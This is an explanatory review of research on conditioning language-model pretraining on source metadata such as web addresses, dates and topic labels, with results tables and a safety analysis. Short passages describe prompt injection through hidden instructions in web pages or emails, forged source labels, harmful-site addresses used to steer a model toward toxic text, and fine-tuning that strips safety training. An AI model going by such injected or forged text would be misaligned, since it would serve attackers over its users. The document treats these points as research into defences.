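# Conditioning pretraining on source metadata as a route to safer language models

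## How a language model handles the origin of its training text

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude acquire most of their knowledge from a huge body of text, much of it from the web, that mixes encyclopedia articles with forum quarrels, textbooks, advertisements and jokes. The model is usually trained on the words alone. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) describes how routine preprocessing discards a document's source, author, date and topic before training starts.

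*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of web pages about Tim Cook of Apple, some of which are biographies and others memes about Tim no longer cooking. A reader who knows which site a page comes from easily discounts the joke, but ordinary training treats both kinds of page as equivalent samples.

Conditioning pretraining on source metadata supplies the missing information. Metadata is information about a document that is not part of its text, such as its web address, date or quality score. A source label is metadata that names where a text comes from. The developer gives it to the model together with the text, so the model learns what kind of writing goes with which label. At least one large released model was trained this way. According to the technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), its developers put a readable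 line with content type, language, domain and source in front of each training text to make learning more efficient. Safety researchers have further hopes for the method, which depend on how a model treats text of unknown origin.

### Tokens, pretraining and post-training

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. During training it predicts each token of a document from the tokens before it, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write the standard objective as the log-probability of the whole document, which splits into one term per token:

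log p(document) = Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

The loss is the negative of this sum, and lower loss means better prediction. It gives a token in a slur the same weight as a token in a proof, and does not reward truth or civility. Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods, offensive comments and people's private details among the things that models learn to imitate as a result.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In the later, shorter stages, called post-training, developers use example dialogues and ratings of answers to turn the base model into an assistant. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the share of training tokens left for alignment and control at the final 1%.

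Predicting human writing accurately requires some model of the person who wrote it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a speech by Barack Obama well requires a model of Obama, and continuing a forum thread well requires models of its participants. On their account, post-training preserves this ability to model writers and refines one character, the assistant, from the many whose text the base model can already continue.

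### Inferring the source from the words

Suppose that a training corpus mixes two sources with recognisably different habits. Castillo and colleagues use Wikipedia and Reddit. A model that sees no labels has to work out from the context, meaning the text so far, which of the two it is probably looking at. Its prediction is then a weighted average:

p(next text | context) = Σ over sources of p(next text | context, source) × p(source | context)

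The first factor is the probability of a continuation given its source. The second, which weights the first, is the probability of that source given the words so far. By Bayes' rule, each new sentence multiplies the odds of one source over another by the ratio of the sentence's probabilities under the two.

As a hypothetical example, suppose Wikipedia and Reddit text are equally common, and the next sentence is an insult 0.1% of the time on Wikipedia and 2% of the time on Reddit. With no context, the model should give an insult a 1.05% chance, the average of the two rates. If the context is one sentence that is four times as likely on Reddit, the odds that the text comes from Reddit become 4 to 1. A second such sentence raises them to 16 to 1, and the predicted chance of an insult rises towards Reddit's 2%.

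| Context so far | Probability that the source is Reddit | Chance of an insult, no label | Chance of an insult, Wikipedia label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.05% | 0.1% |
| One Reddit-like sentence | 80% | 1.62% | 0.1% |
| Two Reddit-like sentences | 94% | 1.89% | 0.1% |

Context sentences can raise the chance of an insult just by sounding like Reddit, even if none of them is rude. Context that sounds like Wikipedia also lowers that chance less than one might expect. After two sentences that are each four times as likely on Wikipedia as on Reddit, the chance of an insult is still about 0.21%, double the true Wikipedia rate. More than half of that 0.21% comes from the remaining 6% chance that the text is from Reddit.

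The equation predates the current interest in labels. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used the same form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In their setting, each document has a hidden "concept", and the model averages over concepts just as it averages over sources above. They built a small artificial corpus this way, and two different kinds of neural network trained on it learned from examples in the prompt. When they varied the data, the hidden structure proved crucial to the effect. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that next-token training on a mixture of sources necessarily produces a model that adapts to its context. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction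 in a Language Model* (2026) also treats a document as the result of drawing a hidden context first and then the words.

Real models follow the arithmetic only roughly. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model with about 8 billion parameters, up to 128 question-and-answer pairs in its context. The answers fitted a particular persona, such as a psychopathic one. They then measured the probability the model assigned to another answer fitting that persona. A Bayesian formula predicted held-out results with an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas, but only when each additional example added less evidence than the one before. A real model would therefore probably shift less after the second Reddit-like sentence than the table shows.

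The shape of their curves also matters for safety, because behaviour changes slowly at first, then switches over a short range of context lengths, then levels off. Enough text made the model adopt personas to which it had initially given low probability. The formula describes averages, and the experiments cover only two-way contrasts in models of roughly this size, so it would be rash to infer a switching point for a much larger system.

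### What a label changes

Conditional training means training a model to predict text given a label that describes the text. When the label names the source, the model computes p(next text | context, source) directly, without having to estimate p(source | context). Conditional inference means supplying a chosen label when using the model, to get the kind of text that had that label in training. In the example, a Wikipedia label keeps the chance of an insult at 0.1%, however much the context sounds like Reddit.

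The last column of the table is an idealisation because it assumes that the labelled prediction does not change with the context. The formula does not guarantee this, since it conditions on the context as well as the label. For example, a Wikipedia article on a literary feud may quote insults, and two hostile sentences should make a third more likely. A trained network also only approximates the formula. Training rarely pairs a Wikipedia label with text that reads like Reddit, and the formula does not determine how much weight a real network will give to each. If the label is just a few tokens at the top of the page, the network may well treat it as one more piece of evidence that later text can outweigh.

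How much a network comes to depend on the label is partly determined by how far the label can reduce its loss, which Castillo and colleagues quantify using entropy, a measure of average unpredictability in bits or a similar unit. A model that ignores the label cannot bring its loss below the entropy of the next text given the context. A model that uses the label can reach the entropy given both the context and the label. The difference is the information the label adds about the coming text beyond what the context already provides.

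For a label that names one of two sources, this gap cannot exceed the remaining uncertainty about the source. In the example, that uncertainty is one bit at the start of a document, about 0.3 bits after two telling sentences, and about 0.01 bits after five. Training on ordinary documents thus rewards the model for using a source label in the opening lines but gives very little reward for using it later, when the preceding text has mostly identified the source. Castillo and colleagues try to counter this by splicing unrelated segments together during pretraining, so that the preceding text predicts less and the label improves prediction more.

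### Labels for origin, content and judgement

A text's origin is one of the things a label can record. Origin labels include the web domain, which Gao and colleagues use, and the country or date of publication. They are useful when a question has several correct answers, such as "Who is the president?", the example in *MAPLE* (2026). That study of news text with geographic labels found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping the labels in pretraining rather than supplying them only at the time of use.

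Other labels describe a text's topic or format. Fan and colleagues used automatic classifiers that sort web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 combinations. These labels can distinguish a medical question from a medical lecture, but they don't indicate the quality of either.

Judgement labels record an assessment of a text, such as its quality, acceptability or safety. Fan and colleagues tested quality scores that rate educational value from 0 to 5. These scores come from a classifier trained on 450,000 web samples that another language model had graded. Korbak and colleagues use a preference score, which is an automatic scorer's estimate of how acceptable people would find a passage. A harm tag marks text that a classifier has labelled unsafe.

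A web address can be attached without judging the page, but it is only a loose guide to quality, since Reddit has patient explanations and Wikipedia has vandalism. A judgement label directly describes the property a developer cares about, but it reflects the mistakes and values of the person or system that made the judgement. Developers can combine the two kinds of label, as *Step 3.5 Flash* does in its line of metadata. Factors other than the kind of label also matter. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), finely graded quality scores helped learning about as much as web addresses did.

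### Four claims about safety

Advocates of labelled pretraining make four claims that bear on safety, and success on one does not imply success on the others.

Steerability is the most direct of them. If a model has learned what follows each label, an operator should be able to obtain a kind of behaviour by choosing the label. Developers need to be able to select a system's behaviour reliably in order to rule out behaviour that nobody wants. Gao and colleagues sampled 4,096 texts per condition and found that putting Wikipedia's address in front lowered the average toxicity score even in a model they had trained without labels, though it lowered the score further in the one trained with them. Any test of steerability therefore has to count only what training with labels adds to the effect of the prompt.

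Calibrated trust means giving a source's claims as much weight as its record of being right warrants. A model that has read both a medical journal and a miracle-cure forum should not average them when someone asks about a dose. The mixture equation gives less reason to expect calibrated trust than it seems to, because it has no term for truth. A label helps a model predict the text of forum posts, and the model can become excellent at that without discounting any of the claims in them. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) gives one reason for optimism. It proposes that models infer from context whether a writer belongs to a truthful group and write accordingly. Simple classifiers reading a model's internal activations could predict whether its answer would be truthful, but it remained open whether those activations track truth or only the surface features of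 truthful-sounding prose.

Source labels could make a model harder to manipulate. Without them, as Castillo and colleagues observe, whoever writes the context controls the model's guess about the source. Assistants receive instructions and reading material through the same stream of tokens, which increasingly includes web pages and emails written by strangers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in such material. A label could stop the attacker from controlling the guess, provided the attacker cannot write the label too. Anyone can type a web address at the top of a message, so Castillo and colleagues built a separate control channel that the text cannot write to. There is some tension with steerability, because a forged label is more useful to an attacker when labels have a stronger effect on behaviour.

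Durability is the claim that safety acquired in pretraining survives later training. It matters because developers and customers routinely fine-tune models (train them further on their own data), and the protection from post-training is often fragile. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) collects evidence that fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples can undo this protection, which appears to work mainly by changing the first few tokens of an answer. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) reports that harmless data can weaken it too, and cites recent studies in which models with safety measures in their pretraining kept their safe behaviour substantially better. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also describes such measures as promising for making models resilient to fine-tuning on harmless data.

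Most of this support is indirect, since safety measures in pretraining include filtering and rewriting text as well as labelling it. The experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changed what the training text said about AI but attached no source labels. Models trained on favourable accounts of AI remained better aligned than the baseline after identical post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs, so pretraining has effects that ordinary post-training does not erase. Korbak and colleagues give a reason to expect this: large models are quite resistant to forgetting their training data, and more so as they grow. The same resistance would preserve both good and bad associations between a label and a behaviour.

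## Putting the source at the head of each document

The simplest way to give a model a source label is to write the label at the top of the document. The network needs no new parts, because it already predicts each token from everything before it. Two projects did most to develop the method. In 2019, Salesforce released CTRL, a model that used labels to let people choose the kind of text they wanted. In 2025, a Princeton group published MeCo, a training recipe that used labels to help a model learn more from the same data. The group found that it could also steer the model with the labels.

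### Control codes

Users of early language models could supply the opening of a text but had no direct way to ask for a genre or source. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters to accept such requests as control codes. Its 140 gigabytes of training text came from named sources, including Wikipedia in four languages, old books from Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews and 45 subreddits (topic forums on Reddit). Each name could serve as a code, so nobody had to annotate the text by hand. The model has more than 50 codes, according to Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*.

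If c is the code and x is the text, ordinary training teaches a model p(x), and CTRL learns

p(x | c) = Π p(token | all earlier tokens, c)

The loss is the standard one, but also conditioned on the code. Keskar and colleagues cut the corpus into stretches of 256 or 512 tokens and put the source's code at the start of each. This probably made the codes stronger, because a stretch from the middle of a document begins without the preceding text, so the code is again the best clue to the text's source.

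The same opening could then lead to very different texts, depending on the code. Given the words "A knife", the model wrote a satisfied customer's review under the Reviews code and a scene with a scream and a giant spider under the Horror code. Users could also combine codes, for example by adding a rating of 1.0 to the Reviews code to get a complaint.

For pages from the wider web, the code was the page's address, and users could make up new addresses. Keskar and colleagues invented a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. The model wrote about George W. Bush and Tony Blair for 2007, Barack Obama and David Cameron for 2014, and Donald Trump and Theresa May for 2018. When the address contained the words "star-spotted", the model wrote an astronomy story if the site was CNN and a story about an actress out in Manhattan if it was an entertainment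 site.

These articles sound right but contain errors. The 2007 web address had a September date, but Blair had left office in June. The 2018 article announces a first meeting between two leaders who had already met in January 2017. The address selected a style and a rough period but did not make the content accurate. The evidence for control also consists of sample texts, with no count of how often a code produced what the user wanted.

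Grover, a close predecessor of CTRL, is a model that writes a news article to fit a given headline. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019) introduced Grover four months before CTRL appeared. It found that people trusted Grover's disinformation more than disinformation written by humans, so control over generated text could already help propagandists.

### Asking which source a text resembles

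CTRL can also run in reverse. The model assigns a probability to any text under each code, and Bayes' rule converts these into probabilities for the codes:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) × p(c)

To find the likely source of a sentence, one scores the sentence under each source's code, multiplies each score by the code's prior probability p(c), and ranks the results. Keskar and colleagues gave every source the same prior because they found that using each source's share of the training data favoured the large sources too much.

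The choice of prior can change which source is more probable. Suppose a sentence is three times as likely under the code of a small conspiracy forum as under the code for general web pages, and the general pages supplied 100 times as much text. Priors based on size make the general web the more probable source by 100 to 3, while equal priors favor the forum by 3 to 1.

The rankings were sensitive to tiny changes in the text. For "Global warming is a lie." with a full stop, the top three sources were forums for unpopular opinions, conspiracy theories and science. Without the full stop, a forum for simple explanations came first, followed by the science forum. According to Salesforce, the full stop marks a complete statement, while the version without one could be the start of a longer sentence.

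The same two forums ranked highest for the opposite claim, "Global warming is a real phenomenon", also without a full stop. Places where people discuss a claim contain both the claim and its denial, so where a sentence would appear is weak evidence of whether it is true. Keskar and colleagues therefore warn that source attribution does not measure truth.

### Dates and web markup as labels

Other researchers soon tried different labels in the same position. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) further trained an existing model of about 740 million parameters on news from 2010 to 2018, with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each passage. They wanted to stop the model from averaging over facts that change, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for. On fill-in-the-blank questions about such facts, the model trained with dates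 scored 29.6 out of 100, against 28.1 for a model trained on the same news without them.

In *HTLM*, Aghajanyan, Okhonko and colleagues (2021) kept some of the markup from web pages, which records information such as a page's title and the category of a block of text. Users could then summarize an article by placing it in a mock web page with an empty title for the model to fill in. In *Conditional Pretraining of Large Language Models*, Rallio (2023) proposed putting descriptive tags and a short synopsis before every training text, and released open models fine-tuned on text in this form.

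Each of these projects used labels for a particular purpose. They left open whether labels would make a general-purpose model better at ordinary tasks, and whether such a model would still work well when given no label.

### The MeCo recipe

Gao and colleagues took up both questions with MeCo (Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown). They label each document with only the domain name from its web address. Most pretraining corpora already include web addresses because they derive from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each training text begins with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", followed by a blank line and the document.

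The model reads the label but does not learn to predict it, because the loss covers only the document's own tokens:

loss = −Σ log p(document token | earlier document tokens, label)

In preliminary experiments, training on the label's tokens as well as the document's slightly lowered the model's scores on later tasks. The developers of *Step 3.5 Flash*, a model with 196 billion parameters, included the label in the loss for roughly the first 3.8 trillion of 17.6 trillion pretraining tokens. They then excluded it, on the hypothesis that the model had learned to use it.

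MeCo trains the model on labelled text for the first 90% of training and on ordinary documents without labels for the last 10%, called the cooldown. The cooldown continues the same training run, keeping the optimiser state and the gradual reduction in the size of the updates. In the main experiments, it used documents that the model had not yet been trained on.

### What labelled training gains

Gao and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, each with and without labels. They used three web corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM. DCLM is a subset of RefinedWeb that a quality classifier selected. The scores below are averages over ten question-answering tests. The prompts contained five solved examples and no label.

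| Parameters | Corpus | Training tokens | Standard training | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | DCLM | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| 1.6 billion | DCLM | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| 3 billion | DCLM | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | DCLM | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| 1.6 billion | C4 | 160 billion | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| 1.6 billion | RefinedWeb | 160 billion | 53.2 | 54.0 |

In the main result, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with MeCo on DCLM scored 56.7 after 160 billion tokens. Standard training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so MeCo used a third less data. Filtering DCLM more strictly, without labels, gave a score of 56.0.

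Gao and colleagues ran each setting only once because pretraining is expensive. To estimate how much chance might affect the results, they took the standard 1.6-billion-parameter model at 90% of its training and finished training it three times on different data. The average scores were 55.5, 55.6 and 55.7, which suggests that a one-point difference is real. But this check probably understates the effect of chance, because the three runs share the first 90% of their training.

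More than half of the one-point gain comes from a single test, OpenBookQA, which asks about elementary science. MeCo scored 51.2 on it and the standard model 46.0. The standard model had scored 50.2 after only 48 billion tokens, so its final score may have been low by chance. But MeCo scored higher on both OpenBookQA and the overall average in all six comparisons in the table. Labels very likely help, but the exact saving of a third depends on a few noisy scores.

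Labelled training did not reliably make the models more truthful when they answered without a label. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, MeCo raised the score by 3.3 points in the main comparison but lowered it by 0.2 to 1.7 points at the other three model sizes on DCLM.

### Why the cooldown is necessary

A model that has only seen labelled documents does badly without a label. When Gao and colleagues labelled all of the training text, their 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 50.3 when tested without labels, more than five points below a model trained the standard way. About three quarters of the loss came from two tests. On CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday knowledge, the score dropped from 64.8 to 37.2, and on the harder of two school science tests it dropped from 42.7 to 28.8.

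The mixture equation suggests as an explanation that the model gets little practice at estimating the source from the words when every training document names its source. The model also has not been trained on any input without a label.

Unlabelled text repaired the damage regardless of when it appeared in training. Mixing in 10% unlabelled documents from the beginning gave an average of 56.4, compared with 56.7 for saving them until the end. Cooldowns of 10% and 20% worked about equally well, but one of 30% lowered the average to 56.2. *Beyond URLs* handles missing labels differently. The researchers replaced the metadata with an empty label on 10% of training texts, then used the same empty label in testing.

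The cooldown has a drawback for safety because it deliberately removes the model's dependence on a label, so a MeCo model will answer whether or not anyone has set one. A developer who wants a model to always depend on a trusted label might prefer that it work poorly without one.

### Random strings work as well as real names

Gao and colleagues also repeated the 1.6-billion-parameter run with different labels to find out which property of the label produces the training gain. They again tested the models without any labels.

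| Label during training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| Last part of the domain, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
| Full address of the page | 56.8 |
| A random string for each domain | 56.7 |
| A short topic written by another model | 56.6 |

Replacing each site's address with a random string left the average unchanged. Every Wikipedia page carried the same meaningless code, and every Guardian page carried another. These codes identify which documents come from the same site but don't connect the site to what people write about it elsewhere, so the grouping alone was enough to produce the whole gain.

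The efficiency gain from labelled training therefore doesn't depend on a site's reputation. Gao and colleagues offer two hypotheses. The model might still learn from the documents themselves which groups contain more useful facts, and give those sources priority. Or the labels might help it organise a large corpus without ranking sources by quality. The results with random strings are compatible with both, so higher test scores after labelled training are not evidence that a model has learned which sources to trust.

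Small sources seem to matter too. Even Wikipedia, the most common site in DCLM, supplies only about 0.26% of the documents. When Gao and colleagues kept the addresses of the most common 2% of sites, which cover 65% of the texts, and marked the rest as "unknown", the average fell to 56.3. The differences between these variants are small and each was run only once, so their exact order may change if the runs are repeated.

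A developer can use topic labels instead of web addresses, but generating them takes substantial computing. Gao and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model read the beginning of each document and write a phrase such as "technology leader biography". This took about 1,500 GPU hours, roughly as much as pretraining the 1.6-billion-parameter model. Labelling a text takes the same amount of computing whichever model is later trained on it, so it adds proportionally less for larger models. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on the same amount of text took 3,085 GPU hours, so topic labels would have increased the total by about half.

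A small model may be enough to label the documents. *KoCo* (Li, Cai and Shen, 2026) labelled documents by source, type of content and how long the information stays valid. Labels from a classifier with 110 million parameters worked about as well in training as labels from a model with 4 billion. In later comparisons of different kinds of metadata, the benefit varied with the label and the setting.

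### Steering with real and invented addresses

Names matter much more for steering, because a user who wants the style of a science quiz can make up a plausible address for one but cannot guess which random string would have the same effect. Gao and colleagues invented an address for each of their ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA and socialskillsassessment.com for a test of social reasoning. They wrote the addresses without trial and error to avoid tuning them to the tests.

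Putting these addresses before the questions raised MeCo's average from 56.7 to 57.2 and the standard model's from 55.7 to 55.8, so training with labels added about 0.4 points to the effect of the prompt. On TruthfulQA, the address of an invented fact-checking site raised the standard model's score by 1.9 points and MeCo's by 1.6, so the training added nothing.

Li and colleagues repeated this kind of test on the Princeton group's released 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model, using a partly different set of ten tests. Adding web addresses to the prompt raised the average score from 52.4 to 53.0, a gain of about the same size, while the TruthfulQA score fell slightly. They did not run the standard model for comparison, so their result supports the overall effect of the addresses but does not show how much of it comes from labelled training.

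Gao and colleagues found larger effects when they removed the solved examples from the prompt and used real addresses. On CommonsenseQA, MeCo scored 54.7 with no address. It scored 60.9 with factmonster.com, a trivia site, and 53.6 with boards.4chan.org, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. OpenBookQA showed the same pattern, with scores of 48.4, 52.4 and 47.8, respectively.

Most of the 7.3-point gap on CommonsenseQA comes from the trivia site raising the score, since the forum lowers it by only 1.1 points. The trivia site's name may help by signalling that a quiz with correct answers will follow, which is a simpler explanation than a difference in trust, where the model draws on better information under the better name. It would also explain why invented quiz addresses helped so little when the prompt already contained five solved questions. Gao and colleagues report this comparison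 only for MeCo, so it is unclear how much the standard model would have gained from the same two names.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern after training the released MeCo model on 8 billion more tokens with their own labels. Its TruthfulQA score was 36.6 without a label, 35.1 with a label for opinions on 4chan and 34.8 with one for personal opinions on x.com. A label for an official FAQ page raised it to 40.4. They conclude that the model has learned which sources are reliable, but the labels changed the type of content as well as the source, and an FAQ page has the same question-and-answer form as the test. A label for official academic documents, which don't have that form, raised the score less, to 37.9.

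All of these tests used models that had been through MeCo's cooldown. In the main model, the link between a name and a kind of text had survived 16 billion tokens of training without labels. This is only mild evidence that such links last, because nothing in the cooldown text contradicted them.

### Less toxic text under a Wikipedia label

The drop in toxicity under Wikipedia's address bears most directly on safety, and it was larger for MeCo than for the standard model. Gao and colleagues had each model write texts of 10 to 128 tokens, either with no prompt or after the address. They scored the texts with Detoxify, an automatic classifier trained partly on nearly two million human-rated comments. They describe the overall effect as a several-fold fall in the likelihood of toxic text.

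Part of that fall comes from the prompt alone, because even a standard model has seen Wikipedia's address in links and citations and can infer that an encyclopedia article is likely to follow.

The test was also the easiest possible for a label, because the context contained no other text that could contradict it. The experiment did not include prompts that would compete with the label, such as abuse from a user or a request for something harmful. Changing the label also changes the subject of the text, not just its tone. An encyclopedia entry on a river has little occasion for insults, so a low score there does not show that the model would stay civil in an argument.

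If one web address can make a model write more like an encyclopedia, another can make it write more like the worst forum in its training data, so people could use the addresses of harmful sources to misuse the model.

In the MeCo experiments, Gao and colleagues studied only English text and base models, and they say they did not examine how labels interact with post-training. *Step 3.5 Flash* was post-trained after learning from labelled text, but the appendix that explains its labels gives no scores for a version trained without them. Post-training could weaken the effect of a source label by making the model's style depend less on the surrounding text.

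## When source labels help learning and when they hurt it

In the main MeCo comparison, every prompt contained five solved examples, which gave the model plenty of text for inferring what kind of document it was continuing. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested what happens when a prompt provides less of this evidence. They used artificial languages because nobody can say exactly what a web page's hidden source is or how much the page's address indicates about that source.

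### Artificial languages with a known source

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing one symbol with several others. In this study, generation starts from a single root symbol and goes through five rounds of replacement. In each round, the rules replace every symbol with two or three symbols of the next level. The result is a text of 32 to 243 symbols, and the model receives only this final text.

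To create different sources, Higuchi and colleagues made two rule books for each of the five levels. For every text, they tossed a fair coin at each level to choose the book, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The five results are the text's metadata.

A toy version with two levels shows how the opening of a text can leave its source unclear. At the first level, book 0 turns the root into A B and book 1 turns it into B A. At the second level, both books turn B into 01, but book 0 turns A into 00 and book 1 turns it into 11. The four resulting grammars produce 0001, 1101, 0100 and 0111. A text that opens with 01 must have used book 1 at the first level, but could have used either book at the second. The third symbol shows which one it used, but a label would have given the model that information from the start.

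The researchers trained small transformers with none, one, three or all five of the coin results before each text. Blank tokens filled the unused places, so every sequence had the same layout. In the labelled runs, half of the training texts had only blanks, so the models also trained on text without labels. As in MeCo, the loss covered only the text.

On test texts without labels, all four models predicted the next symbol equally well on average. To look for differences that the average might hide, Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the coin results from the models' internal activations. After five symbols, the classifiers did clearly better than chance on the model trained without labels, but no better than chance on the models trained with three or five labels. The gap had largely closed after 50 to 100 symbols.

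They also gave each model the opening of a text and checked whether the finished sequence was grammatical:

| Labels in training | 5-symbol opening | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| 1 of 5 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

Source labels hurt far more with short openings than they help with long ones, where the gain never exceeds seven points. A single label did almost no harm with short openings and helped with longer ones, while the full set gave no clear benefit at any length. Leaving half of the training texts unlabelled did not prevent the collapse with short openings, although the study did not include a separate cooldown at the end of training.

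The collapse is hard to reconcile with the same study's finding that the models' losses were practically identical at each position the researchers checked, including the one just after five symbols. A model that could not tell the grammars apart at that point should have predicted the next symbol worse. The tests used different text, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The continuation test took its openings from a pooled grammar in which one text can mix both rule books at the same level, which no training text did. It may therefore partly measure how well the models handle unfamiliar openings. The classifier test used ordinary texts, but a simple classifier can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

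### Why short prompts suffer

Higuchi and colleagues explain the trade-off with the same mixture equation as in the Wikipedia and Reddit example, with grammars in place of websites. A model trained without labels has to learn both factors in the equation, how each source continues a text and which source is likely, from the text alone. A label makes the first factor easier to learn because it identifies the grammar, but it also means the model gets no practice at inferring the grammar from the text. The model should therefore become better at continuing each kind of text and worse at recognising which kind it has been given.

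Suppose the next symbol is always 0 under grammar A and always 1 under grammar B, and a text from A has a short opening that makes A 80% likely. An ordinary model correctly gives A an 80% probability after the opening, but it has learned the grammars imperfectly, so it gives the right symbol only a 90% probability even when the grammar is clear. A model trained with labels gives the right symbol a 98% probability when the grammar is clear, but it cannot infer the grammar from the short opening, so it gives A and B 50% each.

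| Prompt | Ordinary model | Model trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 74% | 0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.02 = 50% |
| Long, both models 99% sure of A | 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 89% | 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 97% |

The labelled model can be slightly worse at guessing and still perform as well as the ordinary model. With these numbers, it does so once it assigns A a probability of 75%, compared with the ordinary model's 80%. Gains and losses can cancel across many prompts, which is how Higuchi and colleagues explain the unchanged average loss.

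When given the correct label, the model trained with labels produces the right symbol 98% of the time, however long the prompt is. Training with labels therefore hurts only people who use the model without them, and it hurts most when the prompt is a one-line question. A developer who attaches a trusted label to every request would avoid this problem.

### Which labels speed up training on web text

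Fan and colleagues looked for the same effect in ordinary English. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that a classifier selected for educational value. Two special tokens marked the beginning and end of each label. They alternated labelled and unlabelled texts in a ratio of nine to one throughout training, so there was no cooldown. The scores below are averages over nine tests run without labels.

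| Labels in training | No solved examples | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Web address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| Web address, with MeCo's cooldown | 46.2 | 46.7 |

Web addresses were the only source labels that helped. With five examples in the prompt, the model trained on addresses scored as well after 60 billion tokens as the ordinary model did after 100 billion. This 40% saving in tokens corresponds to a lead of only 1.1 points, because scores rise slowly late in training.

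The advantage almost vanished when the prompt contained no examples, as we would expect from the grammar study. With no examples, the models trained on quality scores or on topics and formats scored lower than the ordinary model, but they caught up when given five. These differences are all under one point and come from single runs, and none resembles the collapse in the artificial languages. Besides revealing a source, solved examples also show the model what a question looks like and how to answer it, so a longer prompt without worked answers would have been a cleaner test.

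Fan and colleagues could not reproduce MeCo's gain, which they say may be because they used different training data, models and test software. Their corpus contains only pages that had passed an educational filter, so web addresses may have been less useful for telling pages apart. It is also unclear how best to include unlabelled text. Fan and colleagues got better results by mixing it in throughout training, while Gao and colleagues found a small advantage in saving it until the end.

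### Steering by exaggerating a label

Topic and format labels did not speed up learning, but they were the most useful labels for steering. Fan and colleagues used guidance, a technique from image generation that exaggerates a label's effect. The model makes two predictions for each new token, one with the label and one with an empty label. It then chooses tokens in proportion to

p(token | text) × [p(token | text, label) / p(token | text)]^γ

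The steering factor γ sets how strongly the label affects the text. At 0 the label has no effect, at 1 the formula gives ordinary conditional inference, and above 1 it pushes the text further towards the label. Suppose a medical term has a 1% chance without a label and 4% with a health label. The ratio is 4, and γ = 1.5 raises it to 4^1.5 = 8, so the term's weight becomes 8% before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. With the same γ, a word that is half as likely under the label keeps about 35% of its original weight. The method roughly doubles the computation because it makes two predictions for every token, one with the label and one without.

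The researchers gave the models 50 openings about health and 50 about history, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the continuations from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance. For comparison, they applied guidance to a model trained without labels. The table shows how much guidance with γ = 1.5 raised the average grade compared with using no label.

| Subject and label | Trained with this kind of label | Trained without labels |
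|---|---|---|
| Health, topic and format | +1.06 | −0.09 |
| History, topic and format | +1.80 | +0.85 |
| Health, address of a medical news site | +0.51 | +0.14 |
| History, address of Britannica | +1.03 | +1.57 |
| Health, quality score of 5 | +0.49 | −0.28 |
| History, quality score of 5 | +1.09 | +1.52 |

Training with topic and format labels added about one point in both subjects. Results for addresses and quality scores were mixed, and on history the ordinary model gained more from guidance than the labelled one. The grades are also noisy, since the same ordinary model's average for writing about health with no label ranged from 7.75 to 8.37 across the three comparisons. The evidence that labelled training improves steering therefore comes mostly from topic and format labels.

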